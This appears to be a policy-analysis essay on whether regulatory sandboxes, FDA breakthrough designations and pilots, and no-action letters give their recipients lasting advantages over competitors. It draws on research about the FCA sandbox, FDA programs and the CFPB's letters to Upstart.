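Cornelli and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Firms under five years old, which investors know least about, gained most. The effect was about twice as large for venture capital as for other kinds of deal. The number of first-time investors per deal rose by at least 30%, and American investors, who would find a British start-up harder to judge from a distance, took a larger share. Much of the new money arrived before anyone knew how the test had gone, since a test lasts about six months. Investors therefore seem to have reacted to the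 FCA's decision to admit the firm, which is a certification effect.

The evidence for lower regulatory costs is weaker. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, and the researchers infer that these executives needed a case officer's advice less. But a former banker also knows investors and looks credible to them, so the result could also mean that such a firm has less use for the FCA's approval.

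The researchers also considered whether the sandbox helped firms only by giving them good publicity. They rejected this explanation because publicity should have helped all kinds of firm, though they conceded that it might help unknown firms most. The distinction makes no practical difference to a competitor outside the sandbox, which gets neither the publicity nor the approval.

### Stronger before they entered

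Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They asked separately whether sandbox firms did better than other firms and whether they did better after entering the sandbox than before.

The researchers paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up founded in the same year and industry. They had company accounts for 46 pairs and fundraising data for 38. Sandbox firms averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 at the other firms, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter. But they already averaged 19 employees before they entered. After accounting for such differences, the researchers found no significant gain in assets, employees or fundraising after entry. They concluded that the sandbox mostly selected better companies.

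Hellmann and colleagues then looked at start-ups that never entered the sandbox. For each industry, they counted new companies and companies that raised money, from four quarters before a firm entered to four quarters after. More start-ups appeared in an industry two and three quarters after one of its firms entered, and more raised money four quarters after. They suggest that imitation is one reason. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which let the public buy shares in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who launched a similar platform later knew that the FCA was likely to accept the same method.

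If this spillover is real, the sandbox does nearly the opposite of entrenching the firms it admits, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Testing so many quarters will produce a few significant results by chance. The FCA may also be good at spotting industries that are about to grow. The industry categories are also broad. The two most common among sandbox firms were "other information technology and computer service activities" and "computer programming activities," so a new company in the same industry as a sandbox lender might make video games rather than financial products.

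### How both studies can be right

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the second, the estimated chance of raising money in a given quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry. With only 38 sandbox firms, the margin of error implied by the published figures runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The first study's 3.1-point rise is well inside that range, but a 50% rise is outside it, because the second study's sandbox firms raised money in about 20% of quarters before entry, so a 50% rise would be about 10 points.

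The studies also cover different periods. Cornelli and colleagues' data end in mid-2019, when most firms had entered less than two years earlier. Hellmann and colleagues followed firms for up to three years after entry and averaged over the whole period. A burst of fundraising in the first year would be clear in Cornelli and colleagues' results but might be hard to detect in Hellmann and colleagues' average.

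Hellmann and colleagues offer a more technical explanation. The first study let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, location and the sex of its chief executive. Depending on how the researchers scaled these characteristics, its main estimate may apply to one type of firm rather than the average firm. The second study used these characteristics only as controls.

Most likely, the FCA chose firms that were already stronger than average, and admission helped the youngest of them raise money sooner. This advantage is modest, and neither study shows it growing over time. It is also not favoritism if the FCA chose these firms for qualities that its criteria are supposed to reward. Favoritism is harder to rule out when an equally good rival applied later or never heard of the program, and the averages in these studies show little about what happened to such rivals.

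### Testing the sandbox paradox

Knight and Mitchell call it a paradox that a sandbox must favor its participants in order to work. They describe several ways this favoritism could harm competitors, but they wrote before there was much data to test whether it does.

The first is a head start over rivals still waiting for a full license. In its 2017 review of the sandbox, the FCA said the program had cut the time, and potentially the cost, of getting new products to market (Allen 2025, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). But the FCA was evaluating its own program. Under the current timetable, a firm waits roughly three months for a decision, then prepares, may need a restricted license, and spends six months serving a small number of customers. A rival that applied for a full license on the same day might not be far behind. The second British study found no measurable growth, which also counts against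 a large head start, although its small sample could have missed a moderate one.

The evidence that sandboxes give firms an advantage is strongest for funding, at least for the first year or two. Knight and Mitchell's deeper concern is that investors will mistake official favor for quality and back the wrong firm. The evidence leans against this, because sandbox firms were on average stronger to begin with, so the FCA's approval seems to have been an accurate sign of quality. The FCA also keeps applications confidential, so a refusal shouldn't frighten investors away. It does publish the names of firms that begin testing, and it now advises applicants not to come "seeking endorsement," presumably because many applicants wanted one.

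Access to officials is harder to assess. A firm outside the sandbox has to pay lawyers for advice that a participant gets free, and Knight and Mitchell point out that even then it lacks the certainty of an answer from the regulator. The only statistical sign that this advice was worth money is that the effect was weaker for chief executives with legal or financial experience. The FCA offers informal guidance through another program, Innovation Pathways, but *Innovation Insights*, the FCA's report on 2025, shows that the program accepted only 31% of applicants and does not publish their names.

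Some firms also get this access more than once, including seven in the first five cohorts. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial disclosures clearer, took part in the FCA's Digital Sandbox in 2020–21 and its regulatory sandbox in 2022–23, then won a second place in the regulatory sandbox in 2026. The FCA presents Amplifi as a success and notes that it went on to raise about £2.7 million, but a firm promising enough to be admitted might have raised the money anyway. Still, a firm that has been through the process twice knows better than a first-time rival what officials want to see in an application.

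Knight and Mitchell fear that such advantages compound, with each privilege helping a firm gain the next. The funding effect faded, which suggests that this did not happen to the typical participant. It could easily have happened to one or two firms without being visible in the average.

### Banks in the sandbox

Large companies have taken part from the beginning. HSBC and Lloyds, two of Britain's biggest banks, were in the first cohort (Ellis, *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*), and Barclays and Nationwide joined the third (Financial Reporter, *Barclays and Nationwide join next round of FCA's sandbox*). But in 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or Innovation Pathways were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. Under the FCA's criteria, a large compliance staff or a dedicated supervisor also counts against an applicant, which should favor newcomers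 over banks.

When Cornelli and colleagues put the firms linked to large listed companies back into their sample, those firms raised no more capital after entry, and possibly less. This is weak evidence that sandboxes don't favor incumbents. The sample had only eight such firms, and two had raised large sums shortly before they entered. More importantly, a company like HSBC doesn't join a sandbox to attract venture capital, so the capital it raises is a poor measure of what it gains.

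A large company could gain more from helping to shape a rule that its competitors will later have to follow. In February 2026 the FCA chose four firms from 20 applicants to test stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, before it finalized its rules for them. One was Revolut, already among Europe's largest fintech companies. The tests would help the FCA assess its proposed policy, according to Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). If the final rules suit the products those firms tested, the advantage could last as long as the rules do, and a study of fundraising would not detect it. This possibility will matter more as the FCA carries out its plan to encourage more established firms to use its testing programs in 2026–27.

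### Evidence from other countries

Comparisons across countries suggest that sandbox firms don't merely take money that would have gone to their rivals, because total fintech investment seems to rise once a sandbox opens. *Funding for fintechs* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, found that fintech investment as a share of GDP was about 75% higher in the years after a country opened a sandbox than in the years before. The number of deals per person rose by almost a quarter.

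A few dozen sandbox firms raising 15% more each could not produce an increase that large. Perhaps a sandbox reassures investors about a country's whole fintech sector, which would fit the spillovers in the second British study. But governments are more likely to open a sandbox when local fintech is already growing quickly, and investment would then have risen anyway. *Shopping for Convenience?* (Ojeda Plasencia, 2023), a master's thesis on European countries from 2013 to 2021, found no significant relationship between sandboxes and fintech funding. A thesis deserves less weight than the larger study, but its result is a reason not to assume Britain's experience applies elsewhere. Britain attracts more fintech investment than any country except the United States, so its regulator's approval may matter more to investors than approval from most others.

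### Rivals and rejected applicants

Allen, a law professor and long-standing critic of sandboxes, observes that after ten years independent research still deals mainly with what happened to participants. The studies measure funding, patents and survival because databases record them. None of the studies described here followed a sandbox firm's direct competitors to see what share of the market they held five years later, whether they paid more for capital, or whether some gave up. The first cohort entered in 2016, so enough time has passed for such a study.

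Regulators have rarely stated in advance how they expect a sandbox to affect competitors, which makes the results harder to judge. *Efficiency vs. equity concerns in regulatory sandboxes* (Crampes and Estache, 2023) reviewed how agencies prepare their sandboxes and found no systematic effort to model who would gain or lose. Agencies mostly relied on consultation, which works only if the likely losers take part.

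The most useful missing comparison is with firms that applied and were rejected. The FCA turned down 335 applications to its first seven cohorts. Some must have come close, and a firm that barely missed is a much better match for one that barely got in than a start-up of the same age picked from a database. Both wanted to enter and thought they were ready to test, which would remove much of the doubt about timing. If the two groups looked alike five years later, the sandbox probably gave its participants no lasting advantage. Because the names of the rejected firms are confidential, the FCA would have to run this study itself or open its files to researchers.

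## Do the FDA's breakthrough designations shut out competitors?

The FDA has two breakthrough programs, one for drugs and one for medical devices. Neither prevents a competitor from selling its product, because a designation speeds up development without changing the standard for approval. But a competitor without a designation may reach the market later, and a drug company can lose its designation if a rival's drug is approved first. Researchers can learn more about these programs than about Britain's sandbox, because FDA staff have studied the applications the agency refused.

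### The drug program

Congress created the drug program in 2012. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious or life-threatening disease and early results in patients suggest it may be substantially better than existing treatments on at least one clinically significant outcome. The FDA has 60 days to decide on a request.

A company with a breakthrough designation meets the FDA more often, and senior officials help plan its trials. It can also submit its application for approval in sections as it finishes them. The advice on trials is probably the most valuable benefit. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* that FDA scientists know which trial designs and outcome measures have worked for earlier drugs. A company that has brought few drugs to market knows much less. Other programs shorten the FDA's review instead. Priority review cuts the target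 from ten months to six, and the FDA Commissioner's newer priority vouchers cut it further.

The FDA refuses more breakthrough requests than it grants. From July 2012 to June 2016, its drug center granted 133 and refused 182, and companies withdrew another 49, according to *Decisions on Non-oncology Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests in 2017–2019* (Poddar, Raggio and Concato, 2023). Its center for vaccines and other biological products received 27 requests in fiscal 2025 and had granted 10 and refused 13 of them by the end of the year, according to the FDA's *CBER Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests Received by Fiscal Year*.

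The investment bank Jefferies counted 599 breakthrough designations from 2013 to 2025, and about 72% of the drugs designated by 2022 later won approval, according to BioSpace's *Nearly Three Quarters of FDA Breakthrough Designated Drugs Win Approval* (2025). The rate is high largely because the FDA picks drugs that already have good results.

### When a rival's drug wins approval first

Suppose two companies each have a breakthrough designation for a drug against the same disease, which has no approved treatment. Once the FDA approves the first drug, it can rescind the second drug's designation unless that drug is likely to be an improvement over the first. This can happen even if the second drug's own results haven't changed. The second company can still finish its trials and win approval under the ordinary standard, but without the extra meetings and senior staff involvement that come with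 the designation.

The program's purpose justifies this, since patients who already have a treatment need another one less urgently. So it isn't favoritism, though it could still lengthen a company's lead of a few months.

Poddar and colleagues, who work at the FDA, examined all 240 decisions from 2017 to 2019 on breakthrough requests for non-cancer drugs. The FDA granted 47% of requests when the disease had no approved treatment and 28% when it had one. These figures don't isolate the effect of a rival's approval, because the drugs and diseases differed in other ways, but they show that a second product can get a designation. Of the 30 drugs that succeeded despite an existing treatment, 20 showed signs of being substantially better and four were safer. Two only matched the existing treatment, which its manufacturer was about to stop making.

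Companies seem to rarely lose a designation to a rival. The FDA rescinded 8 of the 93 designations it granted in those years, and some of those were for drugs that had done poorly in later trials or that the company had abandoned. The rate may be higher for cancer drugs, which the study left out. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that researchers estimate the FDA has withdrawn about 15% of all drug designations.

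Two features of the program help companies that come second. The FDA treats a disease as having unmet need until every patient has a cure, so if the first drug for cystic fibrosis works only for certain genetic mutations, a drug for the remaining patients still qualifies. The FDA also doesn't count a rival's drug as an existing treatment if its approval is provisional. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug because of its effect on a stand-in measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood, and the approval remains provisional until further studies confirm that the drug helps patients. Such approvals are common in cancer. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* counted 157 designated uses that the FDA approved through 2023. Of these, 87 were for cancers and blood diseases, and 49 of those 87 received accelerated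 approval.

### How much time a drug designation saves

Chandra and colleagues did the most careful study of a designation's value. They used data on 396 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2018, 60 of which had a designation. Designated drugs were more often cancer drugs and more often in other expedited programs, so comparing them directly with the others would have been misleading. The researchers instead matched them with similar drugs from before the program existed, based on type of disease, safety warnings, use of other expedited programs and a few other characteristics. They matched the undesignated drugs with older ones in the same way to see how development times were changing anyway.

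Designated drugs spent 23% less time between the start of their final large trials and the application for approval. In a simpler version of the model, the saving was 356 days. The FDA's review of the finished application got no faster, but a designation isn't supposed to affect that stage. Fast Track, an older program, offers most of the same benefits but not the intensive advice. Its drugs showed no similar gain after 2012, which suggests that the advice made the difference. The journal version by Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) reports the same 23% reduction.

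The true effect may be smaller. The FDA grants designations to drugs with striking early results, and the researchers could not match drugs on the strength of those results. A drug that works unusually well may need less testing with or without a designation. The sample also includes only drugs approved by 2018, so it leaves out designated drugs that failed or were still moving slowly through trials.

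The researchers valued the time saved at just over $5 million per drug, based on the cost of running trials. Developing a drug costs far more, as much as $2.6 billion by some estimates. But their figure leaves out the profits from extra months of sales before the drug's patent expires, which matter most to a rival without a designation.

The benefit seems to have gone mainly to newcomers. When the researchers split companies by experience in bringing drugs to market, the less experienced half saved more in final trials. This counts against the idea that designations entrench large companies, although the saving measured from the start of mid-stage trials was similar in both halves.

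Part of the time saved came from simpler trials. Designated drugs were about 16 percentage points less likely to have final trials that assigned patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to have double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. FDA officials say that this flexibility depends on the disease, not the designation. If so, a rival working on the same disease could run an equally simple trial if it knew the FDA would accept one. The designated company can find this out in its meetings with the agency.

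Faster development could also let unsafe drugs through. Chandra and colleagues cite researchers who had linked faster review to more reported side effects, including Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim, who wrote about the new program in 2014. Chandra and colleagues found no increase in reported side effects per prescription for designated drugs, and could rule out an increase of more than 20%. But they looked only at the first two to six months of sales, so their data would not include harms that take years to appear.

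Doctors may also read too much into the word "breakthrough." According to Chandra and colleagues, a 2016 survey by Kesselheim and others found that physicians often overestimate how well such drugs work. Because of this certification effect, a rival whose drug works just as well but lacks the label could lose prescriptions.

The program may also hurt companies outside it by drawing away the FDA's attention. Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the program, so senior officials had to take time from other work. Chandra and colleagues think they took it from other activities, possibly including work on generic drugs, rather than from undesignated new drugs. If so, the companies that lost attention were not the recipients' closest rivals, but they may include makers of the cheap copies that hold prices down. But the FDA may also learn things from a designated drug, such as a better way to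 measure a disease, that help it advise the next company.

### The device program

Congress created the device program in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, a device must provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also meet at least one of four criteria listed in Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiovascular device approvals continue to lead the FDA's Breakthrough Device Program*: it is a breakthrough technology, it has no approved alternative, it offers significant advantages over existing alternatives, or its availability is in patients' best interest. The last criterion could describe almost any useful device.

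The maker of a designated device can hold "sprint" discussions with the FDA, seek agreement on a trial plan, and have its submissions reviewed ahead of others.

Under the 2016 statute, the FDA can't withdraw a breakthrough designation on the grounds that it has since cleared or approved another breakthrough device. The FDA's list of authorized breakthrough devices includes several pairs of close rivals. In one pair, both systems treat high blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidney's arteries. The agency approved ReCor Medical's system in November 2023 and one from the much larger Medtronic ten days later. In another, both products use software to find signs of a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The FDA cleared Anumana's AI software in September 2023 and Eko Health's software six months later.

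| | Drugs | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Serious or life-threatening | Life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating |
| Further test | Early evidence in patients of a substantial improvement over existing treatments | Any one of four criteria, including patients' best interest |
| Time to decide | 60 days | 60 days |
| Main benefits | Advice on trials, senior staff, submission in sections | Advice on trials and data, priority in the queue |
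| If a rival gets there first | The FDA can rescind the designation | The FDA cannot withdraw the designation for that reason if the rival was also a breakthrough device |
| Designations | 599 from 2013 to 2025 | 1,320 by June 30, 2026 |
| Share that reached the market | About 72% of those from 2013 to 2022 | About 16% of all designations |

The gap between 72% and 16% probably has several causes. Many device designations are recent; the FDA granted between 145 and 206 a year from 2021 to 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Devices also qualify earlier, because they only have to be past the concept stage, whereas drugs need results in patients, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026). A device designation is therefore a much weaker sign of quality than a drug designation, and investors who treat them alike are mistaken.

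Researchers have studied the device program less rigorously than the drug program. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) found that manufacturers had already recalled about one in ten of the breakthrough devices on the market. Without a recall rate for similar devices outside the program, this is weak evidence of whether designation lowers quality. The paper also found that the FDA cleared a notable share of breakthrough devices as equivalent to existing devices, a route that usually requires no clinical trial. That is odd for a program about breakthroughs, but it also means that many recipients relied on an earlier device to reach the market.

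The program may burden small companies more than large ones. Morgan Lewis warns that applying takes substantial time and resources, and that closer FDA involvement can lead to tougher demands for evidence. Large companies can handle both more easily. They may also gain more from payment by Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. According to MedTech Dive, Medicare provides national coverage for up to five breakthrough devices a year, and the industry wants it to cover every breakthrough device. If it did, a designation would affect sales as well as development, and rivals without one would have much stronger grounds for complaint.

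### Why the first device often waits longest

Going first has often been a disadvantage for makers of medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, compared the first device of each new type with the next one to apply. She found that pioneers waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval, which implies a wait of about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for its follower. She estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that early entrants moved through the FDA faster.

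Stern found little connection between how novel a device was and how long approval took. The delay came from uncertainty about the evidence, because the FDA did not know how to judge certain studies and the company did not know which studies to run. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary of the research, reports that Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA later published guidance. Approval times for subsequent applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

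The pioneer thus pays to find out what the FDA wants, and its competitors benefit. Small companies seem to avoid this role. The share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

Stern's data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007, according to a conference abstract of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, so they predate the breakthrough program. The program now gives pioneers the early answers about evidence that they used to lack. If this shortens the 7.2-month delay, it makes competition more even. But the program gives those answers to one company at a time, while published guidance gives them to everyone. Relief for whole categories can also help small companies. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for entire types of device, more companies entered the market and innovation rose, especially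 among smaller and less experienced companies, with no increase in severe adverse events.

### The plan to certify companies instead of products

In July 2017 the FDA began a more radical experiment with medical software, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. Developers update software constantly, but the device rules dated from 1976. Under the pilot, the FDA would assess a company's general ability to make good software. A company that passed could release products after a shorter review, or in some cases without one, while reporting on how they performed in use.

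Brennan (2017) reported in *Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot* that the FDA chose nine companies from 103 applicants for its precertification pilot. They were Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Johnson & Johnson, Roche, Verily (Google's sister company) and three smaller companies, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus and Tidepool. The FDA said in its announcement that it wanted a range of companies and products. Still, MobiHealthNews, in *Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, and Verily among FDA's picks for precertification pilot*, found Apple's selection unsurprising, given the company's close earlier contacts with the agency.

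The FDA set the limit at nine to avoid an approval requirement in the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under the Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Staying below that threshold saved time, but it excluded more than 90 applicants for a reason unrelated to the safety of their software.

In an October 2018 letter, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith objected to the FDA's plan to pre-certify digital health companies. *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (2018), from Warren's office, says that they supported modernizing the rules but doubted that the FDA could legally do it this way. They asked which statute allowed the FDA to certify a company and how the agency would monitor products after they went on sale. According to MedTech Dive,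 they also worried that the agency might stop reviewing some products before sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *Senate Democrats question if FDA's digital health pre-certification will 'compromise public safety'* described the letter as a response to the FDA's recent clearance of the Apple Watch's electrocardiogram.

The nine companies never received an exemption. In 2019 the FDA set out to test the new method by assembling mock applications and comparing the results with those of a normal review, which always determined whether a product could be sold. The companies did get time with FDA officials and a chance to shape the criteria that the agency might later apply to everyone.

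The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) that the approach was not practical under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. Al-Faruque reports in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (2022) that one expert who had warned the FDA about this early on felt vindicated.

One of the legal obstacles protected competitors. The FDA had confined the pilot to the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices. A De Novo decision sets requirements for the whole type, and any later device that is substantially equivalent can rely on them. If the FDA had set easier requirements for Apple, it would have had to offer them to Apple's competitors too. The agency listed this as a problem because it could not keep the experiment within the pilot.

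The report also shows how hard it is to treat companies consistently without criteria. The FDA began its assessments without fixed standards so that it could learn what to look for. It collected 250 possible measures of performance, but the companies worked so differently that it struggled to develop a repeatable method. The results were too vague to support decisions. The FDA also found that assessing a company could not replace checking each product's performance and security, except perhaps for some low-risk products that it had yet to identify.

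Selection did not guarantee commercial success. Pear Therapeutics was in the pilot and had a breakthrough designation for its opioid addiction app, which the FDA cleared in December 2018. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2023.

### Selling before authorization

The FDA's newest pilot, announced in December 2025, gives its participants much more. Under TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), selected companies can sell a digital health device before the FDA has authorized it, as long as they offer it for care under ACCESS, a new Medicare payment program for chronic disease. The FDA promises not to enforce the authorization requirement or certain rules on research with patients, according to Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. In return, the companies share data on how patients fare and must later apply for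 authorization.

The FDA plans to accept up to ten manufacturers into its digital device pilot in each of four areas, including behavioral health and chronic pain, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. It announced the first participant on July 22, 2026, and had chosen four companies by August 21, Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. They include Dexcom, an established maker of glucose monitors, and Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers therapy to Medicare patients.

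TEMPO could do more to entrench its participants than either breakthrough program. A product with a breakthrough designation cannot go on sale until it meets the full standard, but a company in TEMPO can gain patients, revenue and data while it prepares its application. If TEMPO admits ten companies with apps for depression, an eleventh with an equally good app must win authorization before selling it. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* (2026) described the opening of applications as a race.

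Some of the selection criteria fit the purpose of the rules. The FDA weighs the risk to patients, the likely benefit, the company's plan for collecting data and the fit with ACCESS, according to its announcement of the first participant (2026). It also accepts only manufacturers based in the United States (FDA, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*), which is harder to justify on medical grounds. The FDA routinely authorizes foreign devices, and a manufacturer's location doesn't make its app more dangerous, although a foreign company may be harder to supervise.

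### What outsiders can see

A company decides whether the public hears about its breakthrough designation before approval. The FDA generally cannot disclose a device maker's request or its own decision until it authorizes the device. It treats drugs in development in much the same way. Companies have good reason to announce grants but not refusals, so investors hear mostly about grants.

Once a designated drug is approved, the FDA lists the drug, its manufacturer and its approved use in *CDER Breakthrough Therapy Designation Approvals*. For designations that a company gave up or the FDA rescinded, the agency publishes only a count. When the FDA refuses a designation, it explains why in a letter to the company. Poddar and colleagues had access to these letters and found that the most common reason was that the benefit was too small or uncertain, followed by a poorly designed trial. Most refusals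 in their detailed sample had more than one reason. The study could not name the drugs or companies.

This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether large companies do better. The FDA's list of authorized breakthrough devices includes at least seven from Medtronic and six from Abbott, two of the largest device makers. It also includes at least five from Icotec, a small Swiss maker of spinal implants. These counts can't be turned into success rates, because nobody outside the agency knows how many requests each company made. Poddar and colleagues could have compared large and small companies but reported results by disease instead.

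The FDA granted 15 of 16 requests for blood diseases but 6 of 29 in neurology, which raises the question of whether its departments apply the same standard. The blood-disease drugs may have been better, or their benefits easier to measure. A council of senior FDA officials reviews most planned decisions to keep the departments consistent, but it let them refuse 61 of the 147 unsuccessful requests without its review because those requests clearly fell short. Judging whether the council succeeds would take an outside audit of both the refused and the successful applications. The researchers whose work RAPS reported made a more modest proposal, that when the FDA authorizes a device, it explain why it granted the designation. This would help patients and doctors judge the device, and competitors could at least learn what had persuaded the agency.

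## Who benefits when a regulator promises one firm not to enforce a rule?

Competitors can usually read a no-action letter, unlike the FDA's reasons for granting a breakthrough designation, but they may not be able to use it. How much they gain depends on what the regulator explains and to whom it makes the promise.

### How a no-action letter works

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has a written procedure for firms seeking relief from a rule. A firm or its lawyer writes to one of the agency's divisions to describe what the firm proposes to do, setting out the material facts as completely as possible. Staff can refuse the request. If they agree, they reply that they will not recommend enforcing a particular rule against the firm, as long as its account is accurate and it meets certain conditions.

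A no-action letter from CFTC staff binds only the division that issued it, and only the firm it names as beneficiary may rely on it, according to the agency's rule on staff letters in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The CFTC's commissioners can still take the firm to court. Staff can also issue an interpretative letter, which explains what a rule means and also binds only the division, but people other than the beneficiary may rely on it.

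Nobody outside the agency has to respect the promise. In 2014 SEC staff wrote to Walmart that they would not object if it left a proposal from a shareholder, Trinity Church in New York, off its ballot. The church sued anyway. The Third Circuit ruled for Walmart the next year, but it decided the question for itself and described such letters as "only informal views of the staff." A lender with a CFPB letter faces the same risk, and as the CFPB noted in 2025, states can sue the lender under federal consumer law as well as their own.

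Staff can also withdraw a letter, and often reserve the right to do so at their discretion. The CFPB's 2025 policy was more lenient than most. The agency would have given written reasons for a withdrawal and, in some cases, six months to wind down the product. It would generally not have penalized firms for what they did while their letters were in force.

### How SEC letters become precedent

The SEC's no-action letters help firms that never asked for them because the agency publishes the letters together with the requests. It announced this policy in 1970. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, also covers requests for legal advice and exemptions.

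A fund manager who wants to charge fees in an unusual way may find an older letter in which SEC staff accepted almost the same arrangement. The manager's lawyer can compare the two sets of facts. If they match, the manager may go ahead without asking, since staff will probably not object to an arrangement they accepted before. If one fact differs, the manager can ask about that fact alone and cite the earlier letter. The reply is then published as another example, and once there are enough letters, lawyers treat them much as they treat court decisions.

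The SEC warned in 1970 that nobody should regard no-action letters as binding precedents. A firm that relies on a letter written to another firm also takes a risk that the recipient did not, because it may misjudge which facts mattered to the staff. A letter that explains the staff's reasoning reduces this risk. Firms whose lawyers know the letters well still benefit most, but their advantage was presumably greater when a law firm could learn the staff's views only from its own requests.

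### Upstart after 2017

Upstart's first letter was public too, but another lender could make little use of it without the confidential compliance plan. The agency's original 2016 policy reserved such letters for exceptional cases. According to Venable's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter Addresses Alternative Data Underwriting* (2017), the letters also couldn't cover the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, so Upstart had no protection from enforcement of that ban.

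Upstart had to tell the CFPB about the applications it received, how it decided which loans to approve and how it would reduce the risks to consumers. It also had to report whether its model widened access to credit for people lenders had traditionally underserved. Competitors could see how well Upstart thought its product worked from the approval and interest rates it published, but not what the CFPB would want from their own products.

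The CFPB issued Upstart a second no-action letter on November 30, 2020, this time for 36 months. About two weeks later, Upstart's shares began trading on Nasdaq at a valuation of $1.88 billion. In 2021, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through its platform.

Critics had objected to the model before the renewal. In February 2020, senators wrote to Upstart's chief executive about a report that lenders' use of educational data could disadvantage borrowers of color. Several nonprofit groups raised similar concerns around the time of the share sale, and Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an outside monitor. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" gaps in approval rates that disadvantaged Black applicants.

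That finding did not prove a violation, because Upstart could still have offered a business justification for the model. But the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance with the law, and the monitor ended the relationship. The legal question the CFPB had set aside in 2017 remained unresolved.

The second letter ended early because Upstart wanted to change its model. Upstart had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes, and on April 13, 2022, it said it planned to add many new variables. The CFPB wanted time to review them. Upstart then asked to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would have ended it on May 30 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter*, 2022). The CFPB treated this as a request to terminate the letter and granted it on June 8.

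Upstart said it had to keep its models accurate during a period of major economic change (Orrick, *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter*, 2022). It also mentioned the agency's changing priorities (Manas, *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, 2022). The CFPB later complained of "bait-and-switch negotiation tactics" by firms that changed their products after getting a letter, apparently with Upstart in mind. That seems harsh, since Upstart gave the notice its letter required. The deeper problem was that the CFPB had made a promise about the model as Upstart described it, while Upstart's business depended on changing the model.

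Rivals' losses are hard to measure. A bank choosing between two similar lending platforms would presumably prefer the one with a letter, and so might an investor. But Upstart gave up its second letter with about a year and a half left rather than wait for a review, so by then it evidently valued the letter less than a quick update to its model. This suggests the letter was most valuable early on, as a signal to banks and investors, although the CFPB's new leadership disliked such letters and may have made this one less reassuring. Upstart kept whatever customers and loan data the letters had helped it gain.

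More than eight years after Upstart received its first no-action letter, its rivals got something better. The 2026 change to Regulation B covered every lender and had no reporting conditions or expiry date.

### The CFPB's changing policy

The CFPB issued only one no-action letter in nearly three years under its 2016 policy, according to *Facts Matter*, a commentary by the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group. In September 2019 it adopted a more generous policy, under which the agency itself, not just its staff, promised not to act. The first letter under this policy went to the Department of Housing and Urban Development and dealt with funding for housing counseling. Some state attorneys general called the agency's changes "ill-considered" and argued that they undermined state action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial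 Protection Bureau*.

The CFPB also ran a sandbox, and in December 2020 it approved Payactiv, which advances workers part of their wages before payday. No other company in that business received an approval. The CFPB later found evidence that Payactiv's marketing misrepresented the approval as an endorsement of its product. In June 2022 the agency warned that it might terminate the approval, and Payactiv asked to end it. Upstart's certification effect is partly guesswork, but if the CFPB was right about Payactiv, at least one recipient expected its approval to make customers think better of its product.

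The CFPB let its no-action letter and sandbox policies expire on September 30, 2022. It said they had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers and had not been open enough to outsiders. But the Independent Community Bankers of America argued that the policies had fostered innovation, according to its *CFPB Ending No-Action Letter, Sandbox Policies* (2022).

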